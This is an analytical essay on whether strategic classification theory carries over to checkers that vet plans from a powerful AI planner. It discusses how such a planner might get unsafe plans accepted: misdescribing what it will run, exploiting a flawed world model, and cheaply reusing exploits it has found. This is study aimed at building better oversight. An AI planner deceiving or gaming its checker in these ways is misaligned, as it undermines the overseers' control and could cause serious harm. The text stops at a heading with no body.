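# Strategic classification and the checking of plans from a single powerful AI planner

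## The strategic classification game and the plan-checking game

Strategic classification is a branch of machine learning theory that studies how to choose a decision rule when the people subject to it can change the information it uses. Banks, universities and operators of spam filters face this problem. A loan applicant who knows which facts raise her credit score can change those facts, and the score may then no longer measure what the bank wanted to know. The theory treats this as a game between the party that sets the rule and the party that responds to it. Its theorems describe how accurate a rule can be when people respond in their own interest.

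A similar game arises when an AI planner proposes plans and a fixed checker decides which ones are carried out. The planner gains when the checker accepts a plan. It may know how the checker works or learn by trying, and it can revise a plan until it passes. Some researchers hope such checks could make even very capable AI systems safe to use. It therefore matters whether results about students and borrowers carry over to a single capable planner, which depends on how closely the two games match.

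### Jury and Contestant

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) opens with the finding that the number of books in a household correlates strongly with how well the children do at school. In theory, a school could use this number to select students, but books are cheap, and parents who learn of the rule can buy books that nobody reads. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people aim at it. Organisations often respond by keeping their rules secret. Hardt and colleagues consider secrecy a weak defence, since rules leak and outsiders can often work them out from the decisions, and they ask how well a school could do with a rule that everyone can read.

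Their game has two players, Jury and Contestant. The possible inputs (households, say) form a population X with a probability distribution D. A true classifier h gives each input its correct label, +1 or −1, and a cost function c(x, y) gives the cost of changing input x into input y. Jury moves first and publishes a classifier f. Contestant reads f and chooses a response Δ, which maps every input x to the input Δ(x) submitted in its place. The classifier f then labels the submission. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game because one side commits first and the other responds after seeing the commitment.

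The payoffs are:

- Jury: Pr[h(x) = f(Δ(x))], with x drawn from D
- Contestant: E[f(Δ(x)) − c(x, Δ(x))], again with x drawn from D

Jury's payoff depends on whether its verdict on what Contestant submits matches the correct label of what Contestant started with. Most of the difficulty in moving from this game to plan checking comes from using the label of the starting point.

Contestant's best response is the submission y that maximises f(y) − c(x, y). If f accepts x, Contestant submits x unchanged. If f rejects x, acceptance would raise Contestant's outcome from −1 to +1, a gain of 2. Contestant therefore submits the accepted input y with the smallest c(x, y) if that value is less than 2, and otherwise submits x.

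Suppose a book costs 0.02 in these units, and the school wants to admit exactly the children whose households start with at least 200 books. If it publishes a cutoff of 200, every household with at least 101 books gets in, because 99 extra books cost only 1.98. If it publishes a cutoff of 299, a household with 200 books will buy the 99 it needs, but a household with 199 will not buy the 100 it needs, because they cost 2. The school's decisions are then all correct, but some qualified households have to buy up to 99 books to get in.

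The strategic maximum is the highest accuracy that any classifier can reach when Contestant best responds:

OPT = max over f of Pr[h(x) = f(Δ(x))]

In the invented example it is 1, but it can be much lower. If books were free, every household could meet any cutoff, so the school could only admit everybody or nobody.

So far Jury has known everything. A real school knows neither h nor D, and has to learn from labelled examples, although Hardt and colleagues still let it know the costs. They call a learning algorithm strategy-robust for a class of cost functions if it meets the following condition for every distribution D, every true classifier h, every cost function in the class, and every choice of ε and δ. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of examples, the algorithm returns a classifier f with

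Pr[h(x) = f(Δ(x))] ≥ OPT − ε

They prove that an efficient algorithm of this kind exists whenever costs are "separable", a condition that the price of books satisfies.

In this guarantee, δ allows for the chance of an unlucky sample, and ε is a share of the population. The guarantee therefore applies to an average over D and does not restrict which inputs the classifier gets wrong. It is also relative to the best accuracy that any rule could achieve against strategic behaviour, which may be low. If the strategic maximum is 0.7 and ε is 0.01, a classifier can get 31 per cent of cases wrong and still meet the guarantee.

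### Checking a plan before anyone carries it out

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) brings together a family of proposals that all rely on a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect the world. Given a state and an action, it returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next, which lets it represent ignorance about the right probabilities as well as ordinary risk. The safety specification states which effects are acceptable. Formally, it assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of a policy (the rule by which the system chooses its actions) and a world model. The verifier computes or bounds that number, and the system qualifies if the result falls in a permitted range. At best the verifier proves that the specification holds, but a sound upper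 bound on the probability of a violation also counts, and both assurances are relative to the world model.

The formal definition concerns whole policies, but Dalrymple and colleagues also allow the verifier to check a system's individual outputs, which is plan checking. They describe the requirement that the verifier approve every output before it reaches the world as a core feature of the approach. One of their examples is screening DNA sequences before synthesis. The specification rules out sequences that could go into pathogens or toxins, the world model relates molecular structure to disease, and an AI "bioengineering agent" verifies whether the risk of harmful use of a given sequence stays below a conservative bound. This example becomes plan checking if we suppose that a second AI system, the planner, proposes the sequences and a laboratory synthesises those that pass.

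The UK government has funded this idea through its Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which built a programme around a "gatekeeper", a specialised AI that would work out the consequences of another AI agent's actions and keep the agent within agreed limits. The programme has since changed course, moving £18 million into tools for formal modelling and verification. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis of May 2026, programme director Ammann attributes this move to faster AI progress than expected, and reports that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper workflow has become less likely. She adds that as machines take over the search for proofs, what people have to trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions".

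*SAGE* (2026) describes a modest gate that checks the steps of a language model's household plans in simulation and blocks faulty steps before they run. For a planner with no other safeguard, the gate raised the rate of successful steps by 0.107. The gains were smaller and not statistically significant for planners that already gave their plans more structure, because those planners made fewer mistakes for the gate to catch. These results show that a gate can stop mistakes, but they are weak evidence about how it would perform against a planner that searches for bad plans the gate will pass, which is when checking becomes a game.

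The two games line up as follows.

| | Strategic classification | Plan checking |
|---|---|---|
| Who moves first | Jury, by publishing a classifier | The developers, by fixing the checker |
| Who responds | Contestant, on behalf of a whole population | One planner |
| Starting point | The original input x | The draft: what the planner would submit if there were no checker |
| What the rule judges | The altered input Δ(x) | The submitted plan |
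| Cost of a change | c(x, Δ(x)) | What the planner gives up of its own aims, plus the effort of searching |
| Basis for judging | Labelled examples and known costs | A world model and a safety specification |
| Correct answer | The label of the original input | Whether the plan carried out is safe |
| Guarantee | Accuracy within ε of the strategic maximum, with probability at least 1 − δ | A proof or bound, relative to the world model |

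Some of these matches are inexact. Contestant is formally a single player, but it responds on behalf of every household in the population. With only one planner, D has to become the distribution of drafts that the planner would produce across its tasks. The draft may also be hypothetical, unlike a household's original books. A planner can search for acceptable plans from the start and never write a draft, so the draft is defined as what it would have submitted without the checker. The analogy can be adjusted for these differences, but not for the difference over the correct answer, because that changes what counts as a mistake.

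### Whether the label belongs to the draft or to the plan

Buying books for the attic increases the number of books in a home without making a child a better student. In *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements*, Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues (2026) use "cosmetic" for responses like this, which change the features but not the true label. They write x^f for the best response to a classifier f and define the classical error as the probability that f(x^f) differs from the label of x. Their alternative is the probability that f(x^f) differs from the label of x^f.

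Plan checking usually calls for scoring the submitted plan instead of the original draft. If the laboratory synthesises the submitted sequence, that sequence does the good or the harm, and the draft has no effect. An example from Hardt and colleagues already shows the difficulty with scoring the original. A spammer can get past a filter by removing the malware link from his message, and they count the revenue he loses as the cost of the manipulation. But the message is also less harmful without the link, and the classical score still treats it as the message he first wanted to send.

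Scoring a checker by the planner's draft, as the classical score does, would count some correct verdicts as errors and some wrong ones as successes. If the draft is unsafe and the planner repairs it, the checker correctly passes the safe plan that is submitted, but the classical score records an error. If the draft is safe but an over-strict checker would reject it, the planner may instead submit a dangerous plan that passes, which the classical score records as a success.

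In the classical game, even a Jury that knows the true classifier h perfectly cannot simply publish it and accept whoever passes. The school with the cutoff of 200 knew exactly which children it wanted but still admitted many others. When the label belongs to the submitted plan, the Jury can publish h and every plan that passes will be safe, however easy manipulation is and however clever the planner. Manipulation can cause a false acceptance only where the checker disagrees with h.

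Nobody has h for plans of any consequence. The world model is only an approximation, and the specification often relies on proxies for harm. Dalrymple and colleagues invoke Goodhart's law, by which a proxy can agree with people's judgements of harm in normal situations but diverge from them once a system optimises for it. They conclude that a specification may need to be highly accurate to stay reliable when applied to a strong planner.

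### Misdescribing a plan, exploiting the world model, and making the plan safer

A planner whose draft would fail has several ways to get a plan accepted, and they call for different defences.

The planner can misdescribe what it will do. For example, it can file a harmless sequence and send a different one to the synthesiser, or list a script as routine maintenance when it has quietly rewritten that script. The classical game fits this case without modification, because the change is cosmetic and the label still depends on the draft. A direct engineering remedy is to make sure that what runs is what the checker examined. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) studies a setting with this property, in which an assistant submits a plan as a program and a gatekeeper looks for a finite, mechanically checkable certificate that settles whether to admit it. Plans in ordinary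 language are harder to pin down, because a step such as "decide how to proceed when the results arrive" leaves most of what matters outside the text.

The planner can also submit an accurate description of a plan whose effects the world model mispredicts. The laboratory synthesises exactly the approved sequence, which is harmful even though the world model rated it harmless. Tying execution to the text does not prevent this, because the text was accurate. This can happen without any intention to deceive, since a planner that generates many candidates and keeps whatever passes will keep harmful plans that the world model misjudges along with the safe ones. The case fits poorly into the classical theory because the change to the plan is real and can leave the world worse off than the draft would have.

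Or the planner can make the plan safer, for instance by removing the hazardous segment of a sequence. The designers of a checker want this response, and the classical theory does not allow for it either.

Later work also allows for real improvement. *On classification of strategic agents who can both game and improve* (Ahmadi, Beyhaghi and colleagues, 2022) gives each agent an initial position, a perceived position and a true one. A loan applicant who rearranges her spending across credit cards changes only how she appears to the bank. If she takes a money-management course, she may also become a better borrower. In the paper's linear model, each feature is either a gaming feature or an improvement feature, and agents raise whichever feature adds the most to their score per unit of effort. If that is an improvement feature, the bank can publish the true standard and do as well as possible.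 If it is a gaming feature, the bank can raise the cutoff to cancel the gaming, as the school did, but it then loses the applicants whom a better rule would have led to improve. For a planner, the corresponding comparison is between the effort needed to make a plan safer and the effort needed to find an unsafe plan that passes the world model's check.

Ahmadi and colleagues also ask how many good loans a bank can make while making no bad ones, which is close to what one would want from a checker for dangerous plans. They give an efficient algorithm for the case where the bank chooses from a finite list of criteria. Suppose an agent's easiest way to satisfy the bank is to game one of the criteria on the list. The bank must strike that criterion, because gaming it would remain the agent's easiest option on every shorter list that included it. Repeating this step until no such agent remains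 leaves the longest list that admits no gamers. If the bank instead tolerates a fixed positive number of bad loans, maximising the good ones becomes NP-hard. The method's weakness for plan checking is that the bank has to know which routes are gaming, and a developer who knew which plans the world model got wrong would correct the world model.

Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, explain why that information is hard to get. They define gaming as changing the prediction without changing the target, and improvement as changing both. They imagine a software company that favours applicants who contribute to open-source projects. The rule improves applicants if contributing makes people better engineers, but if better engineers just tend to contribute more, it produces more contributions without more skill. A correlation between contributions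 and skill is consistent with both explanations. Miller and colleagues prove that designing rules which reward improvement is as hard as discovering the causal structure that connects the features to the target. In plan checking, the world model has to supply that causal knowledge, and an error in the model can make a dangerous change look like a safety measure.

Models of improvement often rule out this danger by assumption. Shrivastava and colleagues assume that the chance of a good outcome never falls as any feature rises, and that the relation between features and outcomes stays the same when agents move. A best response can then only raise an agent's true qualification. With a single feature, the best cutoff lies between the one set by ignoring strategic behaviour and the one set by treating all of it as cosmetic, so a bank that allows for improvement can be somewhat more lenient than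 under the classical theory. A planner that exploits its checker's world model breaks the assumption, because its changes raise the plan's predicted safety while the actual safety may fall.

There is also an argument for strictness. Naggita's doctoral thesis, *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026), builds on *PAC Learning with Improvements* (2025). She observes that false rejections matter less when rejected agents can improve and try again, while false acceptances matter more because agents may "improve" towards a point that the rule wrongly accepts. She finds that a sufficiently cautious rule can sometimes achieve zero error where this is not possible under the standard theory. A developer could take this as a reason to use a strict checker and let the planner revise. But the few unsafe plans that the checker still accepts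 would then matter a great deal, since a planner under pressure to revise may end up at one of them.

### What the theorems take for granted

How much harm those plans do depends on how easily a planner can reach one, how many different agents face the checker, and how bad a single false acceptance would be. The classical theory makes an assumption about each. Jury knows the manipulation costs, which are high enough relative to the gain from acceptance to limit how far Contestant will move. The inputs come from a varied population, so a rule that fails on some households can still be right about most. The loss counts every wrong verdict equally.

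## What known and bounded manipulation costs contribute

In Hardt and colleagues' game, acceptance is worth 2 to an agent, so agents move only if the change costs them less than 2. More generally, if acceptance is worth G and each unit of change costs k, an agent moves less than G/k units.

The bound must apply to the ratio of gain to cost. Doubling the value an agent places on acceptance lets it get exactly as far as halving the cost of each step, so a high manipulation cost means little unless we also know what acceptance is worth to the agent. Both quantities are hard to estimate for a planner. Its cost is the effort of searching plus whatever it gives up of its own aims, and its gain depends on what the accepted plan would achieve. It has more reason to keep revising a plan that would achieve a great deal than a routine one, so a ratio measured on routine plans could be far too low for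 the plans that matter most.

A reliable bound on manipulation costs would let developers tolerate an imperfect checker. Suppose the checker wrongly accepts some unsafe plans, but the manipulation cost of changing the planner's draft into any of them exceeds the value of acceptance. The planner will then not make the change, and the checker's errors do harm only when a draft is already one of those plans. Without the bound, developers need some other reason to think that the planner will not end up with one of them.

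### A scoring example

Suppose a checker scores each plan, and the scores of the planner's drafts are spread evenly between 0 and 2. Only the half that score above 1 are safe. Acceptance is worth 2 to the planner, which can raise a plan's score without making the plan any safer, at a cost of k per point.

If the checker accepts scores of at least t, a draft with score x gets through when k(t − x) is less than 2, or equivalently when

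x > t − 2/k

The developers want this cutoff to fall at 1, so they should set t = 1 + 2/k, which is 3 when k is known to be 1. No draft starts at 3, but every safe draft can get there for less than 2 and no unsafe draft can, so all the verdicts are correct. However, even the best draft has to spend 1 on useless points. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld (2024), in *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs*, observe that for a common class of cost functions, a learner who can anticipate the responses loses no accuracy to gaming. They think this makes Goodhart's law less of a problem, since much of the practical difficulty lies in not knowing how people will respond.

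The result depends on k being what the developers think it is. If they set the threshold at 3 and the true cost differs from 1, the outcomes are these:

| True cost per point | Drafts that pass a threshold of 3 | Wrong verdicts | Threshold that would be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | All | 50%, all false acceptances | 5 |
| 0.8 | Those above 0.5 | 25%, all false acceptances | 3.5 |
| 1 | Those above 1 | None | 3 |
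| 1.25 | Those above 1.4 | 20%, all false rejections | 2.6 |
| 2 | None | 50%, all false rejections | 2 |

If developers know the manipulation cost, they can compensate for a low one by raising the threshold, but only as far as the scale allows. If scores cannot exceed 10, the right threshold of 1 + 2/k is out of reach once k falls below 2/9, or about 0.22. Any threshold that lets all the safe drafts through then also lets some unsafe ones through. Below 0.2, it is worth raising even a draft that scores 0 to a perfect 10. A real checker has such a ceiling if, for example, it scores plans by an estimated probability of safety, which cannot exceed 1.

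Small errors in the cost also matter more when the cost is low. At k = 1, an error of 0.01 shifts the cutoff by about 0.02 points. At k = 0.25, the right threshold is 9, but if the true cost is 0.24, the cutoff falls from 1 to 0.67 and a third of the unsafe drafts pass.

### Separable costs

The example has a single score with a price per point. Hardt and colleagues prove their main result for a wider class of cost functions that they call separable, which have the form

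c(x, y) = max{0, c₂(y) − c₁(x)}

Here c₂(y) is the cost of the destination and c₁(x) is a credit for the starting point. The definition also requires every value of c₁ to be a value of c₂, so Contestant always has some option that costs nothing. Buying books fits this form. A household that wants to own 100 books and already has 50 pays for the other 50, and one that already has 120 pays nothing. The form also covers a cost function under which each feature of an application costs a fixed amount to raise and nothing to lower.

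Separability makes the problem easy because, under any rule Jury publishes, everyone who needs to move has the same least costly destination, which is the accepted input with the lowest c₂. If s is that lowest value, the people who end up accepted are exactly those with c₁(x) > s − 2. This condition depends on the rule only through s, so Jury can replace any rule with a threshold on c₂ and still accept the same people.

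That leaves one number to learn. The algorithm takes the labelled examples and computes from each a candidate threshold, at or just below the highest price that this person could pay. For each candidate it uses the known costs to predict which of the examples would get through, counts the errors, and keeps the candidate with the fewest. Hardt and colleagues prove that this meets their strategy-robust guarantee, for a given ε and δ, provided the number of examples m satisfies

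2√(ln(m+1)/m) + √(ln(2/δ)/(8m)) ≤ ε/8

For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, about 400,000 examples are enough. The condition does not depend on the true classifier h, which can be arbitrarily complex, even too complex for any efficient algorithm to learn in the ordinary setting. This is possible because Contestant's movements blur the distinctions that a finer rule would draw.

A planner's manipulation costs are probably not separable. If they were, the same accepted plan would be the least costly substitute for every rejected draft. But an accepted plan for synthesising a chemical may be a good substitute for a rejected synthesis plan and no substitute for a rejected plan to reorganise a company's accounts. How much the planner gives up of its own aims depends on the particular pairing of draft and substitute, so it can't be captured by assigning a fixed cost to each plan.

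Each accepted input y lets in the group of people who can reach y for less than 2. Separable costs make these groups nest, so Jury only chooses how large a group to admit. With general costs, the groups can overlap in any pattern, and Jury has to pick a collection of them that takes in the qualified people and leaves out the rest. Hardt and colleagues show, by a reduction from the standard logic problem 3SAT, that computing the strategic maximum to within 1/|X|^η is NP-hard for any constant η > 0, where |X| is the size of the population. This holds even when the costs behave like distances, every input is equally likely and Jury has the correct label for each one. The result is about close approximation in the worst case, so it leaves open whether a developer could find a decent rule for a particular planner. But it also assumes that Jury can list the whole population, which is impossible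 when the population is all possible plans.

A version of the algorithm still works if Contestant has several routes to acceptance, each with a separable cost, and always takes the lowest-cost one. Its running time grows as m to the power of the number of routes, where m is the number of examples, so a million examples and four routes could take on the order of 10²⁴ steps. Any cost function on a finite population X can be described this way, but it may need as many as |X|² routes. The method therefore suits a planner with a few known ways to raise its score better than a capable planner that can find new ones.

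### When manipulation is free

Now let every change cost nothing. As with free books, a rule that accepts even one input ends up accepting everybody, and the only alternative is to reject everybody. So with p as the share of the population whose correct label is +1,

OPT = max(p, 1 − p)

which is the accuracy of the better of the two constant rules. In the scoring example that is 0.5. Costs do not have to reach zero for this to happen. It is enough that every input is within reach of every agent for less than acceptance is worth, which is why the scoring example collapses at a cost of 0.2 per point.

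Randomising the rule does not help. If the rule accepts each input with some probability and agents respond to those probabilities, they all submit the input most likely to be accepted. Everyone then has the same chance of acceptance, so the expected accuracy is a weighted average of the accuracies of the two constant rules, accepting everyone and rejecting everyone.

The learning theorem holds even when the manipulation cost is zero, since zero is a separable cost function. The algorithm still comes within ε of the strategic maximum, but so does a rule that ignores its input. This problem may not be visible in the accuracy figure. If 99 per cent of drafts are safe, a checker that accepts everything scores 0.99 and has no effect on the planner.

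The argument assumes that the correct label belongs to the draft. If the label instead depends on the safety of the submitted plan, then under free manipulation the planner will submit whichever accepted plan it likes best, regardless of the draft. The outcome then depends on whether that plan is safe. A planner that has no use for the unsafe plans that the checker wrongly accepts will not submit them, however fast its search becomes. Faster search lowers only one part of the manipulation cost. The other part is how far the planner must compromise its own aims, and this falls to zero only if some accepted plan serves those aims as well as the draft did.

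A more common situation is that some features of a submission are free to change and others are not. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld give a bound that shows what a rule should do about them. They study linear rules, which multiply each feature by a weight, add up the results along with a constant, and accept if the total is at least zero. The cost of a change is a non-decreasing function of the distance moved, measured so that some directions can be more expensive than others. A matrix Σ sets these relative prices. If u* is the greatest distance that the gain from acceptance will pay for, and β is the list of weights, then the most an agent can add to its total is

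u* · ‖β‖*,Σ

The second factor, the dual norm of β, is the largest increase in the total that an agent can get by moving one unit of distance. The proof is that an agent who can move only a fixed distance will move in the direction that raises the total fastest, and the dual norm is defined as the rate of increase in that direction.

With ordinary straight-line distance and a separate price pᵢ for each feature, the bound becomes

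u* · √(sum over i of (βᵢ/pᵢ)²)

Take two features with weights of 1 and let u* be 2. If both prices are 1, an agent can add at most about 2.8 to its total. If the second price drops to 0.01, the agent can add about 200, and the second weight must also drop to 0.01 to bring the figure back to 2.8. As the price goes to zero, any fixed nonzero weight lets every agent reach acceptance, so a freely alterable feature must have a weight of zero if the rule is to distinguish between agents. A ceiling on the feature changes little, because every agent can reach it for free and get the same bonus, which gives no information about any of them.

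When a classifier stops using a feature, it loses the information that feature provided. A plan checker may have to give up features that the planner can write at will, such as a statement that a step is reversible or a reassuring explanation of the step's purpose. Giving credit for such statements may help the checker judge plans that were written without the checker in mind, but it may also make the checker easier to pass for a planner that knows about the credit.

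### Guessing the costs wrong

Nobody hands a developer the planner's cost function. An obvious approach is to estimate it, design the checker for the estimate, and hope that a small error in the one leads to a small error in the other. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld prove that in general it does not. Take any two cost functions c₁ and c₂ with different price matrices, and any number a between 0 and ½. They construct a population in which

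- for each of the two cost functions, some linear rule makes no errors;
- every rule that is perfect under c₁ has error a under c₂, and every rule that is perfect under c₂ has error 1 − a under c₁.

(The published theorem prints c₂ as the last cost, but the proof shows that it should be c₁.)

The construction places the qualified and unqualified agents very close together, on either side of a boundary. A perfect rule has to set its threshold inside a narrow window, whose position depends on how far agents can move. If the window is narrow enough, even a slight change in the costs shifts it so that it no longer overlaps its old position. The same happens in the scoring example if all the drafts score either 0.99 or 1.01. A threshold of 3 still separates them perfectly at k = 1, but it passes all of them at k = 0.98 and none at k = 1.02.

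The larger of the two errors comes from overestimating the cost of manipulation. In the proof, agents can add more to their totals under the cost function c₁ than under c₂. A designer who assumes c₂ when agents face c₁ sets the threshold too low, and every unqualified agent gets in. If 1 per cent of the population is qualified, 99 per cent of the verdicts are wrong.

This is a worst case, and most populations do not crowd around the boundary. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld therefore also work out a gentler one. The two groups are equally common, and each follows a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with the same spread σ in every direction, centred at a distance m from the midpoint between the groups. The best rule for a known cost is the ordinary best rule with its threshold raised by exactly the amount that agents can add. A wrong cost misplaces the threshold by some distance s, and the error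 rate rises by

Φ(m/σ) − ½[Φ((m − s)/σ) + Φ((m + s)/σ)]

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With m at 2σ, the best rule gets about 2.3 per cent of cases wrong. A threshold misplaced by 0.1σ adds only about 0.05 percentage points, one misplaced by σ adds 5.7, and one misplaced by 2σ adds 23.

Small displacements do little harm in this setting, but a small error about a low-priced feature can cause a large displacement, because s depends on the inverses of the prices. Suppose there are two equally informative features, u* is 2, σ is 1 and m is 2. If both features have a price of 1 and the designer overstates one price by 0.01, the effect on accuracy is negligible. If one feature instead has a true price of 0.09 and the designer takes it to be 0.1, the threshold is off by about 1.6 and the error rate rises by 14 percentage points. A capable planner would use the low-priced features,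 and a developer has to know their prices most accurately.

Some evidence suggests that even a rough estimate of manipulation costs can help. Hardt and colleagues tested their algorithm on review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, using a cost function they assumed to be only roughly right. They tried both more and less gaming than the theory predicted, and the algorithm still beat a standard classifier, even when there was only a little gaming. But a rough estimate is more useful against spammers, because there are many of them and their habits leave traces in data, than against a single planner that can look for a manipulation the estimate missed.

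Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld show why guessing the manipulation cost too low can fail, even though a cautious designer might do so to avoid underestimating how far agents can move. In the scoring example, a designer who assumes a cost of 0.5 will set the threshold at 5. If the true cost is 1, only drafts above 3 could reach that threshold, so nothing passes and half the verdicts are wrong. A high threshold relies on qualified agents raising their scores to meet it, and they cannot raise them as far as the designer assumed. All of these errors are false rejections, though, and low guesses look much better when false acceptances are what matters (see "Counting errors when one error can be catastrophic").

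### Preparing for a set of possible costs

Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld's own remedy is to stop relying on a single guess. The designer names a set C of cost functions that should contain the true one, and looks for the rule whose worst result over the whole set is as good as possible:

min over β of max over c in C of the expected loss of β under c

The setting is one-shot because the designer has to commit to a rule once, with no trial deployments. The cases the paper considers include those where "even a single bad round could be very harmful", so this is one of the few results in the field with stakes like those of plan checking.

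Counting errors directly makes for an intractable calculation, since an agent's response can jump when the rule changes slightly. So they replace the error count with a smoother loss that is never smaller:

max{0, 1 − y(βᵀx + u*‖β‖*)}

Here y is the correct label and βᵀx is the agent's total before it moves. The formula scores each agent as though it had raised its total by the most that its costs allow. The costs enter the formula only through one number, the dual norm, so the worst cost in the set is easy to find for any given rule. The algorithm sorts the training examples and scans the possible values of the dual norm. Finding the best rule is harder, because the loss can have several local minima and a search can stop at one that isn't the lowest. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld fix this by adding a penalty proportional to the dual norm. The algorithm then alternates between finding the worst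 cost for the current rule and adjusting the rule to reduce the loss under that cost.

After T of these steps on n training examples, with probability at least 1 − δ, the rule's worst error rate over the whole set is at most the best worst-case loss that any rule could achieve, plus a term of order

LB/√T + (X + u*)(B + √ln(1/δ))/√n

In this expression, X bounds the size of the training examples, L bounds how steeply the loss changes, and B bounds the dual norm of every candidate rule under every cost in the set. The part that depends on T shrinks as 1/√T, so quadrupling the number of steps halves it. A second algorithm that uses small batches of data achieves nearly the same rate.

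The bound is less useful for plan checking when a feature is easy to manipulate, because B becomes large. The dual norm divides each feature's weight by its manipulation cost, so if the set includes a cost of p for a feature with weight βᵢ, B must be at least |βᵢ|/p. Each time the lowest cost in the set halves, B doubles, and keeping the same bound takes about four times as many steps and examples. As the lowest cost approaches zero, the bound soon exceeds 1 for any realistic amount of data, and it then gives no information about the error rate, which can't exceed 1 anyway.

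The designer can keep B small by giving zero weight to every feature that might be nearly free to manipulate, provided other features remain. If every feature might be nearly free to manipulate, only the constant is left, and the lowest loss it can achieve is twice the share of the smaller group. When half the drafts are safe, that loss is 1, so the guarantee is only that the error rate is at most 100 per cent.

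In the scoring example, errors rise quickly as uncertainty about costs grows, even when costs are well above zero. If k lies between 0.8 and 1.25, the best threshold is 3.05, which gets at most 22.5 per cent of verdicts wrong. A threshold of 3, chosen by assuming that k is 1, gets up to 25 per cent wrong. If the developers know only that k lies between 0.5 and 1, no threshold can guarantee an error rate below 50 per cent, because any threshold's cutoffs for k = 0.5 and k = 1 are 2 points apart, which is the full range of the drafts.

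So the developers have to decide how low a cost to include. Including near-zero costs makes the guarantee empty, but if they leave such costs out, the guarantee covers a planner only on the assumption that it has no low-cost way to pass. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld state that their result does not cover a true cost outside the set. They conjecture that performance would decline gradually under suitable smoothness conditions, but leave the question open. There is little reason to expect a gradual decline when a planner discovers a flaw in a world model, since the discovery can take the cost of a false acceptance from prohibitive to trivial in one step.

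### Learning the costs from experience

In most work on unknown costs, the designer learns from mistakes by repeatedly publishing a rule, seeing how agents respond and revising it. Shao, Blum and Montasser (2023), in *Strategic Classification under Unknown Personalized Manipulation*, give clear results for the case where agents differ in their ability to manipulate and the designer is never told each agent's ability. In their main model, each agent can move to any point within its own radius of where it starts. The designer knows the distance measure but not the radii, and has a finite list of candidate rules, one of which would make no mistakes.

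If the learner sees each agent's original features before choosing a rule, it can learn quickly. It computes how far the agent would have to move to satisfy each candidate rule, and uses the candidate whose distance is the median. If that rule rejects an agent it should have accepted, the agent could not move that far, so every candidate that requires at least that distance would also have rejected it, and the learner can discard them all. If the rule accepts an agent it should have rejected, the learner can discard every candidate that requires that distance or less. Each mistake removes at least half the list, so with 1,024 candidates the learner makes at most ten mistakes.

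The number of mistakes depends heavily on when the learner sees the original features. If it sees them only after choosing the rule, it can in some cases be made to err 1,023 times with the same list. Shao and colleagues illustrate this with a star, which has a centre and many points around it. Each outer point has one candidate rule that accepts that point alone. When the learner tries one of these rules, an unqualified agent can be at exactly that point, so the learner wrongly accepts it and eliminates only one candidate. Randomising the choice of rule spreads the mistakes over more rounds, but enough rounds will still produce nearly as many. If agents can reach arbitrary sets of points instead of everything within a radius, the number of mistakes can grow roughly in proportion to the length of the list even when the learner sees the original features first.

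A planner's checker seems to fall on the unfavourable side of each of these distinctions. The planner may never write a draft for its developers to see. What the planner can reach depends on what it can find, and a plan that differs from the draft in every line may be easier to find than one that differs in a single number. Above all, the learner gets its information by making mistakes, and some of them are false acceptances. A bank can accept some bad loans in order to learn a better rule, but this reasoning does not extend to a plan that causes a catastrophe. Developers can run the rounds in simulation, where an accepted plan harms nobody, but what they learn is useful only if the planner responds there as it would outside the simulation.

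Some of these methods also do not need to assume that agents best respond. *Strategic Classification with Unknown User Manipulations* (Lechner, Urner and Ben-David, 2023) requires only that the observed manipulations are feasible. This weaker assumption better fits a planner that searches imperfectly, and it removes one way a model of the planner could be wrong. The learner still has to publish rules repeatedly to discover which manipulations are possible.

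### When the rule changes the costs

The discussion so far assumes that a rule does not change the agents' manipulation costs. When American colleges stopped requiring admission tests during the COVID-19 pandemic, demand for test preparation fell and applicants spent more on essay coaching and extracurricular activities. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (Alhanouti, Bayraksan and Naghizadeh, 2026) models how this year's rule affects next year's manipulation costs.

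The model has two stages. In the first, the designer knows the manipulation costs and publishes a linear rule, whose weights determine the set of possible costs in the second stage. The designer observes the actual cost from that set before choosing the second rule. The designer therefore picks the first rule to minimise the first-stage loss plus the worst possible second-stage loss, assuming the second rule is the best one for the actual cost.

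In a simulation of university admissions based on real statistics about test scores and extracurricular activities, Alhanouti and colleagues compared this forward-looking designer with one that ignored the effect on future costs. The forward-looking designer did slightly worse in the first stage, with an average loss of 26.80 against 25.92, but much better in the second, with 7.43 against 23.74, for a total of 34.23 against 49.66. Most of the improvement came from raising the cost of manipulation. In the second stage, applicants made an average of 2.50 manipulations under the forward-looking rule and 18.33 under the other. The researchers specified how the weights affect later costs, so the simulation shows how much a designer can gain from knowing that relationship, but it does not test whether real designers could learn it.

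Plan checking could benefit if designers can raise manipulation costs as well as predict them. Developers might choose a checker that is somewhat less accurate on ordinary plans because planners will find it harder to exploit later. But a checker can also lower manipulation costs over time. The first search for an unsafe plan that passes may be long and difficult, but a planner that remembers the result, or trains on it, can reuse the trick with almost no effort. Alhanouti and colleagues assume that the factor by which costs change is strictly positive, so manipulation costs never reach zero. They also assume that the designer knows the costs in the first stage. For a planner facing a fixed checker, that starting cost is the effort needed to find the first successful exploit, and researchers have to measure it.

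## How cheaply planners exploit a fixed model, and whether audits can deter them

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured something close to this effort. They had standard planners search for plans that a fixed world model rated well, carried out the plans in a simulator, and recorded how success changed as the search continued. An adversarial example is an input optimised until a model gets it wrong, such as a mosaic of coloured blocks that an image classifier labels a tabby cat. Tian and colleagues found that plan search can produce the same kind of error even when nobody is trying to fool the model.

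### How a longer search makes plans worse

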